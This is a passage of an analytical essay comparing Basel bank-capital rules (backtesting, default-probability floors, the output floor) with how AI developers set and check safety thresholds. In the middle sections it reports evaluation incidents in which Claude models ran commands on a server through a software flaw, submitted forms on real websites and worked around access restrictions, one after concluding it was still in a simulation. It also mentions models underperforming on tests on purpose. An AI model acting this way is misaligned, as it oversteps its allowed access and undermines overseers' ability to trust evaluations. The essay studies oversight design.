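Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 borrowers, the bound is 1.5%, thirty times the 0.05% the bank claims. To lower the bound to 0.05%, the bank would need about 6,000 borrower-years without a default, which would take these 200 borrowers thirty years.

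Correlation between borrowers weakens the evidence further, because a year without defaults may only mean that the economy did well. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, calculated the effect using a correlation of 12%, the lowest in the Basel formula for companies. For 300 borrowers without a default, the 95% upper bound on the probability of default rises from 0.99% to 2.78%.

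Observing borrowers for more years lowers the bound considerably. With 700 borrowers in one year, the bound is still 1.45%, but if the original 300 go five years without a default, it falls to 0.37%. The 0.37% figure assumes that one year's economy is only weakly related to the next. If good years tend to come in long runs, five years without a default are weaker evidence of low risk.

### Cautious estimates from scarce data

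Pluto and Tasche, who then worked at Germany's central bank, proposed using the upper bound as the PD. In one example, a bank has 100 borrowers in its best grade, 400 in the middle grade and 300 in the worst, and none has defaulted. The method relies on no judgment by the bank except its ranking of the grades.

For the worst grade, the bank can use only that grade's 300 borrowers, which gives a PD of 0.99% if defaults are independent. Borrowers in the middle grade are at most as risky as those in the worst, so the bank treats both grades as equally risky and pools their 700 borrowers, which gives 0.43%. For the best grade, it pools all 800 borrowers and gets 0.37%. The estimates rank the grades in the right order even though no borrowers defaulted.

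The result depends heavily on the confidence level. For the worst grade, the estimated PD is 0.23% at 50% confidence and 2.28% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche thought levels below 95% seemed more appropriate, but the data cannot show which level is right. A bank that switched from 95% to 50% would cut its estimated PD by three-quarters, even with no new information about its borrowers.

Tasche later worked on an alternative in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011). With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the 95% bound is almost five times the observed rate of 0.1%, which Tasche considers very conservative from a practitioner's point of view. For a Bayesian estimate, the bank chooses a starting assumption about which PDs are plausible, instead of a confidence level, and updates it with the data. If it assumes that every PD is equally likely, 200 borrowers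 without a default give an average estimate of about 0.5%.

Some banks instead use the default rates of rating agencies' grades. Pluto and Tasche object that this may rank borrowers correctly but leaves the level of the default probabilities unproven. Another method follows borrowers as they move into weaker grades and from there into default. A bank can then estimate the default probability of a safe grade in which nobody has defaulted, as long as there are some defaults in the weaker grades.

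### What could count as an outcome for an AI evaluation

A developer that places a model below a threshold is also predicting that nobody will get the model to do certain things. Later evidence can contradict that prediction. Users may find an ability that the tests missed, or an incident may show that the model or its safeguards work less well than the developer thought. Testers may get a higher score from the same model with better elicitation. If the developer also forecast the next model's scores, that model may score higher than forecast.

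Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to check several of its earlier conclusions. This makes it look worse than developers that publish less, just as a bank that discloses its exceptions looks worse than one that keeps them private.

### The filters that were off

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against biological misuse and rated the risk from its models in this area as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the February rating to low in August.

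Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic admitted that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

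After finding the gap, the company had a Claude model search all the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses.

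Finding no real misuse in a sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts does not rule it out in the rest. By the same calculation as for borrowers without defaults, as many as 34 of the 378 could have involved real misuse, and there would still have been a 5% chance that the sample contained none. This matters because Anthropic thought that a would-be attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. Still, the conclusion that the gap is very unlikely to have caused harm may be right, because most of the conversations were short.

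No attack had occurred by February or by August, so a count of catastrophes would have been the same on both dates. Anthropic changed its rating because it learned that a safeguard had not been working everywhere. It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A bank supervisor would draw a similar conclusion from an exception caused by missing data, because the error casts doubt on the rest of the system.

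### Incidents that waited in the transcripts

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from very low in February to low in August. The Next Web attributed the change to a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

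Further searching turned up more cases, which Anthropic described in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and said they had minimal impact.

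A trading loss appears in the bank's accounts the next day whether or not anyone looks for it, but an AI incident can go unnoticed in a transcript for months. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard the developer searches, so the rise between June and October is poor evidence that Anthropic's models were getting worse.

It is also unclear how many incidents should change a rating. Anthropic said that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, although its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that senior staff had argued on both sides. A bank's multiplier normally rises by 0.40 if it has five exceptions, but there is no such numerical rule for "low" and "very low".

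A developer can also leave outcomes out of its assessment. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) excluded most of the evidence gathered after the release of Claude Opus 4 because it wanted an argument that would also apply to later models. This is understandable, since a new model has no such evidence yet. But the excluded evidence was the best available test of whether the argument had worked for Opus 4.

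### Forecasts and late discoveries about AI research

Anthropic's February conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research was close to being a forecast for a set period. It rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about the following three months, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The forecast seems to have held, as METR accepted in May, but one success is weak evidence that the method is reliable. A VaR model that covers only 97% of days also occasionally has a year with few losses above its estimate. Sixteen colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other provide less evidence than 16 independent observers, just as 16 borrowers in one industry provide less evidence than 16 in different industries.

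The August conclusion that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2 is harder to check, because METR's later estimate was too uncertain to confirm or refute it. If this were a backtest, the result would fall in the yellow zone, and Anthropic would have to show that its method was sound.

This is also the closest public case to a developer's tests missing an ability, since Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. The company admitted to investors that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration in time, which amounts to reporting an exception.

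Outsiders have published forecasts that are easier to check. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by independent forecasters, gave dates for stages in the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of that timeline. Anthropic also has forecasts for its future models, but it redacted them from METR's study.

### Retesting old models

There are few clear cases of a later test overturning a developer's conclusion about the same model. Such a test would have to use the version the developer assessed, with safeguards in the same state, and change only the elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar test when it raised the limit on the amount of text a model could use, but it was not checking a developer's threshold decision.

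Retesting also requires tasks that the model has not mastered. If a model solves 98% of a test, better elicitation can raise its score by at most 2 points, even if it reveals much more ability on other tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But a test that a new model has saturated may still work for checking an earlier decision, because the older model was further from a perfect score.

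### What the absence of a catastrophe can prove

No AI model has yet contributed to a catastrophe of the kind the thresholds describe. Suppose developers had released 20 frontier models and each had been in use for a year. The calculation used for borrowers without defaults would give a 95% upper bound of 14% per model per year on the chance of a catastrophe. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

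Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes all the models are equally dangerous. If each new model is more capable than the last, the record of the older ones is weaker evidence about the newest. A bank would have the same problem if it replaced its borrowers every year with riskier ones.

An upper bound on the risk should be based on how many capable people have seriously tried to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Counting a billion users without a catastrophe would give a misleadingly small bound, because almost none of them tried to cause one.

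### Why safeguards blur the record

Failed attempts could provide some of the missing evidence, as borrowers' downgrades do for banks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the blocked activity included research that could have led to biological weapons.

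These cases show that people try to misuse the models. But Anthropic published a selection of cases in which it disrupted the activity, so they do not show how many attempts it missed, or how many of those it would have caught with better monitoring. If the number of disrupted operations rises next year, attackers may have become more active or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

If a filter stops a request before the model answers, the developer learns that the filter worked but not whether the answer would have helped the person who asked. Better safeguards therefore make the public safer but leave less evidence of what the model could do without them.

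Banks have a milder version of this problem when fee income hides trading losses, and the Basel Committee addressed this by testing on hypothetical results as well as actual ones. An AI developer could similarly replay blocked requests, in a secure environment, to a copy of the model without safeguards, and have experts judge how useful the answers would have been. Very few people should see the answers, since they could be dangerous. This would also miss the most skilled attackers, who are less likely to trigger a filter.

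### What a backtesting record would contain

For a proper record, developers and outside evaluators would have to write down their predictions before learning the outcome.

| Entry | VaR backtest | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The loss that the bank should exceed on 1% of days | A range for a model's score, or a task that it cannot do, with a probability |
| Date | Every trading day | Before release, and before wide internal use |
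| Conditions | The previous evening's positions | Model version, time, money and tools, with safeguards on or off |
| Outcome | The day's profit or loss | Retests on fixed dates, incidents and replayed requests |
| Exception | A loss above VaR | A score above the range, or a success at the task |
| Cause | Faulty data, a weak model, bad luck or trading during the day | A faulty test, weak elicitation, bad luck or tools invented later |

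The record would have to include every prediction, even the uneventful ones, or it would contain only the cases somebody chose to publish. It should also include how many transcripts the developer searched for incidents and how, because a low count can come from a brief search. Evaluators would need continued access to old versions of a model to retest them.

Even commercially sensitive forecasts can be backtested. A developer could give its forecasts to an auditor in advance, and the auditor could publish only how many failed. The more forecasts that fail, the larger the safety margin the developer could be required to use in its next threshold decision.

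The main limitation of this comparison is the small number of predictions. Suppose a developer sets an upper limit for the next model's score on each of 20 tests, and gives each score a 90% chance of staying below its limit. If those chances are accurate, two scores should exceed their limits on average. Suppose also that the results are independent and a supervisor objects if five or more scores exceed their limits. An accurate forecaster then has only a 4% chance of facing an objection, but a developer whose limits hold only 75% of the time has a 41% chance of avoiding one. With 100 forecasts and a cut-off of 16, the accurate forecaster's chance of facing an objection is still about 4%, but the poor forecaster's chance of avoiding one falls to about 1%.

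However, scores on different tests of the same model are not independent. If the model turns out better than the developer expected, it will probably exceed many of the limits at once, just as many borrowers default together in a recession. A hundred scores from one model may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few independent forecasts would, and each developer releases only a few frontier models a year. Developers could build a record faster by also making forecasts for the internal versions they train between releases.

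## Floors, standard measures and the removal of internal models

When borrowers seldom default, backtesting can take decades to show that a bank's estimate is too low. Regulators have therefore added limits that work even if nobody finds the error. Some set a minimum for the estimate, and others are calculated without it. For a few risks, regulators no longer accept banks' estimates at all.

### Minimum values for PD and LGD

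The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms raised the minimum probability of default (PD) a bank may use for a company from 0.03% under Basel II to 0.05%. For a 2.5-year loan with a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, this raises the lowest possible risk weight from 14.4% to 19.7%. The reforms also set a minimum LGD of 25% for unsecured loans to companies under the advanced approach.

These minimums rule out only extreme estimates. A bank that reported both of them for a mid-sized company would have a risk weight of about 11% and need less than 0.9 of capital for a loan of 100. If the company had no credit rating, the standardised approach would require 8. The minimum PD would also have done little about the problem Behn and colleagues found in Germany, where the safest-looking quarter of loans had an average PD of 0.06% and a default rate of 0.53%. Closing that gap would require a minimum about ten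 times higher, which would penalise loans to companies that really are that safe.

For loans to large companies, the reforms fix LGD at 40% instead of letting banks estimate it. The LGDs that Firestone and Rezende found at nine American banks give an idea of the effect on a loan of 100 million with a PD of 1%.

| | Bank's own LGD | Capital using its own LGD | Capital using 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
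| Bank with the lowest LGDs | 27.9% | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Median bank | 40.7% | 6.7 million | 6.6 million |
| Bank with the highest LGDs | 58.1% | 9.5 million | 6.6 million |

The fixed value removes the reward for a low estimate but also cuts the most cautious bank's capital requirement by almost a third. If that bank was right about how little it recovers from defaulted loans, it now has too little capital. Regulators accept some such errors in return for a number that no bank can influence.

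### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio is not adjusted for risk. It is a bank's Tier 1 capital divided by its total exposures, which are roughly its assets plus its derivatives and commitments to lend. The Basel minimum is 3%, plus a buffer for the largest banks.

Suppose a bank has Tier 1 capital of 10 and total exposures of 250. Its leverage ratio is 4%, and lowering its risk estimates does not change that. The 3% minimum requires 7.5 of Tier 1 capital. The risk-weighted rules require Tier 1 capital of 8.5% of risk-weighted assets (RWA), including the buffer, which is less than 7.5 once RWA fall below about 88. If the bank cuts its reported RWA from 100 to 80, the part of the cut below 88 does not reduce the Tier 1 capital it must hold.

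This works as a backstop because a bank cannot lose more on a loan than the borrower owes, so total exposures roughly cap losses, however bad the bank's models are. The drawback is that it counts a government bond the same as a loan to a failing company. In late 2025, American regulators relaxed their own stricter version for the largest banks, partly because they thought it discouraged those banks from dealing in government bonds.

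### Operational risk

Operational risk covers losses from fraud, system failures, lawsuits and similar events. Basel II let banks model it but required them to estimate the operational loss they would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Few banks had ever suffered a loss of that size, so banks combined their own records with other banks' losses and scenarios imagined by experts. The Basel Committee decided that these models were too complex and their results too hard to compare, and abolished them in its 2017 reforms.

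The replacement is a formula based mainly on the bank's size. It starts with a measure of income called the business indicator. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion needs capital of 12% of the first billion and 15% of the second, or €270 million in total. The formula then adjusts this for the bank's losses over the past ten years. If those losses averaged €18 million a year, the requirement stays at €270 million, and if they averaged €36 million, it rises to about €335 million. National regulators may switch off this adjustment, as the EU and the UK have done, so a bank there with a long record of fines needs no more capital under the formula than one of the same size with no fines.

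Operational risk resembles the dangers in AI safety frameworks more than any other risk that banks have modelled for capital purposes. The worst events are rare, people often cause them deliberately, and past losses are a poor guide to future ones. After more than a decade of trying to improve the models, regulators dropped them and based capital requirements on bank size instead.

### The 72.5% output floor

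The output floor applies to a bank's total RWA. The bank calculates the total with its approved models and again with the standardised approach, and then applies this rule:

RWA = the higher of internal RWA and 72.5% of standardised RWA

If the internal figure is 60 and the standardised figure is 100, the bank must use 72.5. Its capital requirement at the 8% minimum rises from 4.8 to 5.8. If the bank has capital of 6, all of it common equity, its capital ratio falls from 10% to 8.3%. This leaves so little of its buffer that it must retain all its earnings.

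Capital floors are older than the 2017 reforms. Basel II had a temporary floor, based on Basel I, that started at 95% and fell to 80% within two years. The Committee's members settled on 72.5% for the new floor after long negotiations, and the number was not derived from a theory of risk.

Once the floor applies, a bank saves no capital by lowering its estimates further, and the supervisor doesn't have to prove any of them wrong. But the floor limits only how far the internal figure can fall below the standardised one. Suppose an honest bank reports 90 and a less honest bank with the same loans reports 73. The second bank has understated its RWA by almost a fifth, and the floor has no effect on it.

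High estimates in one part of a bank can also offset low ones in another. Suppose a bank's company loans have RWA of 60 under the standardised approach but only 30 under its models, while its other loans have 40 under the standardised approach and 45 under its models. The internal total is 75, which is above the floor, even though the models have halved the figure for company loans.

### Timetables in Europe

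The EU began applying the floor at 50% in 2025 and is raising it in steps. The UK is due to start on 1 January 2027 and reach the full level at the same time as the EU. The floor makes no difference to the bank with internal RWA of 60 until 2028.

| Year | EU floor | UK floor | RWA the bank must use | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55% | None | 60 | 4.8 |
| 2027 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 4.8 |
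| 2028 | 65% | 65% | 65 | 5.2 |
| 2029 | 70% | 70% | 70 | 5.6 |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5 | 5.8 |

Until the end of 2032, EU law also lets a bank calculating its floor give a company without a credit rating a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own PD for that company is no higher than 0.5%. The floor therefore depends partly on the bank's own estimates, although it was designed not to. For a loan of 100 to a company with a PD of 0.6%, reporting 0.5% instead would lower the loan's contribution to the floor from 72.5 to 47.1. The bank gains most from a small understatement when the PD is just above the threshold, and an AI developer with a yes-or-no threshold has the same problem.

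Europe has limited internal models without abandoning them, and they still cover most lending at the EU's largest banks.

### The American plan to drop credit models

The United States has had a stricter floor for years. Under a 2010 law, the largest American banks must calculate their capital ratios twice, once with internal models and once with the standardised approach, and the lower ratio counts. A credit model can therefore raise such a bank's capital requirement but can't reduce it below the standardised one.

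On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed to stop using banks' internal models for credit and operational risk and to keep them for market risk. This division fits the evidence, since supervisors can backtest trading models far more quickly than credit models. The largest banks would make a single calculation under a new standard framework. The agencies also proposed to apply the market-risk rules only to banks with at least $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities, up from $1 billion (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

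The March package replaced a 2023 plan that R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) calls controversial. Both plans would have dropped credit models. Gayed reports that the 2023 plan would have raised requirements for major banks by double-digit percentages, whereas the agencies expect one of the 2026 proposals to lower Tier 1 requirements by 4.3% for the banking subsidiaries of large regional groups and by 7.1% for banks with less than $100 billion of assets. Removing models therefore doesn't have to raise capital requirements, because regulators choose how high to set the standard weights.

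The proposal had no implementation deadline, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) warned that banks' risk teams would struggle to get resources without one. Shortly before comments closed on 18 June, banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the central bank to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The board has scheduled its vote for 10 December 2026, and the final text may differ from the March proposal.

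### The case for keeping models

The main argument for internal models is that flat weights encourage banks to take more risk. Suppose a bank can lend 100 to either a safe company or a weak one, both unrated. The profits in the table are invented, and the capital figures use the official risk weights for a 2.5-year loan with a loss given default of 45%.

| | Safe company, PD of 0.1% | Weak company, PD of 5% |
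|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit after expected losses | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Capital under the bank's model | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| Return on that capital | 21% | 13% |
| Capital if the output floor applies | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Return on that capital | 9% | 26% |

The bank earns more on its capital by lending to the safe company under the model, but by lending to the weak one once the floor applies. Jackson described this distortion under Basel I, and it can return whenever a flat requirement is the one that limits the bank.

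Supporters of floors reply that a model gives the right incentives only if its estimates are accurate. German banks' PDs were furthest from actual default rates for the loans that looked safest, so part of the apparent sensitivity to risk was error. Regulators can also apply several limits together. A bank that reacts to the leverage ratio by buying riskier assets will have higher RWA, and one that reacts to risk weights by lowering its estimates will eventually reach the floor or the leverage ratio. Combining limits makes the rules more complicated, however, and a bank's incentives then depend on which limit is tightest that year.

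The disagreement is over whether the bias in banks' estimates is larger than the error in the regulator's weights. The answer probably differs by type of loan. Banks see many defaults among households and small businesses and can learn from them, so the case for models is strongest for those loans. Defaults are scarce among large companies and other banks, so using the standard weights there sacrifices less accuracy. The Basel reforms roughly follow this distinction, while the American proposal would remove credit models for both groups.

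### Training compute as a floor for AI

A floor for AI would need a measure that a developer cannot lower through its own judgement, and safeguards determined by the result. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the obvious candidate. Legislators already use it to decide which models their rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26.

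Compute has some of the appeal of the leverage ratio. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to judge, for example, how good a model's weapons plan is. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure against records of chips and electricity.

A compute threshold weakens over time because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he counts operations as California's law does, most of that year's Claude models fall outside the state's definition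 of a frontier model.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a fifth each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 4 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Total exposures keep their meaning over time because a bank can still lose at most 100 on a loan of 100 in ten years' time, whereas a compute figure doesn't limit the harm a model can do.

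Regulators could lower the compute threshold each year as algorithms improve, but they would need to know the rate of improvement, and developers have the best data on that. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. The threshold would therefore again depend partly on developers' own figures. Lowering it would also cover many models that are harmless because their makers used older methods.

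Compute may be more useful for deciding which companies to watch than which models are dangerous. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rule based on the total compute a company controls would cover a developer that trains small but very capable models, and would be harder to avoid than a limit on each training run.

### A common minimum set of tests

Regulators could instead require every developer to run the same tests, with the same scoring and minimum budget. A model that scored above a set cut-off would need certain safeguards, whatever the developer concluded from its own assessment. The developer could still treat a model as more dangerous than its score implied, but not as less dangerous.

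A percentage like 72.5% would make little sense for such tests. RWA are amounts of money, so one figure can be 72.5% of another. Capability has no comparable unit, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a measure of AI capability on which each point is the same improvement. A model that scores 80 on a hacking test isn't twice as dangerous as one that scores 40. A common test can therefore support a cut-off or a few ordered levels, but not a rule that a developer's figure must be at least some percentage of the standard one.

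Fixed tests also age quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A separate Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

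The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack gives a rough idea of how long a hard test might last. With a fixed limit on text, the average number of steps models completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8 in eighteen months. At that pace, a model would complete all 32 about four years later, or about two years later if the pace doubled. Both estimates are probably too long, because models allowed more text already get further. The output floor, by contrast, will have taken just over twelve years from agreement to full effect. A common test set would need a body that could replace tests within months, without a new law or an international negotiation each time.

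Saturation does less damage to a safety floor than to a measure of progress. If every new model passes the cut-off, every new model needs the safeguards, which errs on the side of caution. But applying safeguards to every model is expensive, so developers will press for a higher cut-off, perhaps with good reason. A low score from a capable model is more dangerous. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for a developer to cause a low score on purpose, but it does not help if the model performs below its ability or if the tests leave out the real danger.

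### Presuming that a model has crossed

A regulator could also presume that a model has crossed a threshold until its developer shows otherwise. This presumption does not require an accurate measure of danger.

The EU has a limited version of this. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. But the presumption only concerns whether the Act's stricter duties apply, not whether the model has reached a particular dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily gone further in some cases by applying stronger safeguards because they could not rule out a danger.

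Voluntary caution is least reliable when the evidence is unclear. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* agrees with Anthropic's decision to release that model under the ASL-3 safeguards, but argues that the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down and was not on track to work reliably for Claude Opus 5. A binding presumption would keep the safeguards in place during such a breakdown, rather than leaving the company to decide what to do once its tests become inconclusive.

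A presumption needs a simple trigger to work. The trigger could be compute, despite its faults, or a score on a common test. It could also be a comparison with earlier models, so that any model at least as capable as one that already needs the safeguards would need them too. That would stop a developer from treating each small improvement as too minor to matter. The rule would also have to specify the safeguards, as the standardised approach specifies risk weights. This is fairly easy for weapons risks, because developers already run filters and protect their models against theft, but nobody has agreed on standard safeguards for AI that speeds up AI research.

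The presumption has a drawback similar to that of flat risk weights. If evidence can never rule out a danger, the presumption applies to every frontier model permanently. A developer then gets no relief for building a safer model or testing it more carefully, so it has less reason to do either. Developers therefore need a realistic way to rebut the presumption, with a published standard of proof and a reviewer who has time to apply it.

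### Mehta's standard factors

Mehta has worked out an AI counterpart to risk-weighted assets in some detail. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, and its main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the compute used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A is the model's autonomy, on a scale where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

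In Mehta's example, a company uses a hypothetical Model X as a research agent. C is 3 × 10^26, and A is about 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). R is about 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25), because only about 400 researchers use the model but its code feeds into production systems. Multiplying the central values gives 3.15 × 10^25, but the rule uses the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10^25. This puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

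The range for A is wide because the company disclosed only part of what the model can access. If fuller disclosure lowered the upper values to 0.75 for A and 0.18 for R, the result would be about 4 × 10^25, and Model X would fall below the strictest tier. This gives the company a reason to disclose more, just as a bank with better data can justify a smaller margin of conservatism.

Two more measures affect the safeguards. One is the number of hours testers have spent attacking the model, with more weight given to testers who are independent or have fuller access. The other is a score for how consistently the model behaves under pressure.

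| Measure | Model X | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| ECAR, using the top of each range | 6.4 × 10^25 | Starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Because of these results, the company would have to isolate the model from most of the network and stop it from writing to production code until an independent audit. The company could not give the model more users or tools, and would need an independent evaluation before asking for a lower tier.

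Mehta expects companies to game these numbers, as banks have gamed RWA, and proposes three defences. Standard tables would show any trained evaluator how to set A and R. Companies would publish both their own ECAR and the figure from the standard tables. Auditors could check the factors, with penalties for serious misreporting.

Suppose the company chose the lowest values in its ranges and reported an ECAR of 1.65 × 10^25, while the standard tables gave 3.15 × 10^25. Readers would see that the company's figure was 52% of the standard one and could ask why. Mehta sets no percentage, but a floor of 72.5% would make the company use about 2.3 × 10^25. Unlike test scores, ECAR has a unit that allows this calculation.

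The measure has its own weaknesses. C depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress, which Kaplan's figures suggest is hard for outsiders to make. A and R are relative to the rest of the industry. If a rival deploys a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's A and ECAR both halve, although the model is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this re-anchoring a strength because it keeps the measure up to date, but with a fixed tier boundary it would loosen safeguards as the industry advanced.

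The testing hours are easier to verify, but they measure effort rather than what the testers found. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours. Fully independent testers with complete access could supply these in 412 real hours, and the company's own team could do so in about 1,370, so the company could meet the standard without any more outside testing. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and suggests discounting hours spent repeating old attacks.

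### Where the analogy with Basel breaks down

Mehta names several conditions that bank regulators have and AI regulators would lack. One is that a bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who finds a missing loan knows that another entry in the accounts must also be wrong. An AI system's capabilities do not have to add up to a total, so an auditor could miss one without any other number looking odd.

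Investors who distrust a bank's reported figures can also sell its shares and bonds, and everyone else can see the warning in the falling price. No market continuously prices the danger from an AI developer's models. Listing the developer on a stock market would help only a little, because a share price reflects losses to shareholders, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

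AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last for years. Mehta would base the safeguards on recent trends and tighten them immediately after a dangerous test result. This would shorten the delay, but somebody would still have to score the models, check the disclosures and update the tables just as quickly.

Mehta also addresses the objection that the system could give false assurance by presenting estimates built on other estimates as ratios and tiers. Mehta proposes treating the numbers as measurements that still need calibration, and testing them in exercises such as a simulated model theft. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a legislator who copied the illustrative thresholds into law would be ignoring the need for calibration. Publishing two figures is the least risky part to adopt early, because a large gap between them gives an auditor something to investigate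 even if both are wrong.

Finally, a central bank can lend to banks in a crisis and gain time when their capital buffers prove too small. No institution can do the same if a misaligned AI system spreads. Mehta concludes that this makes safeguards put in place beforehand more important. It is also a reason to set an AI floor more cautiously than the banks' 72.5%, which regulators chose knowing that central banks could step in if it proved too low.
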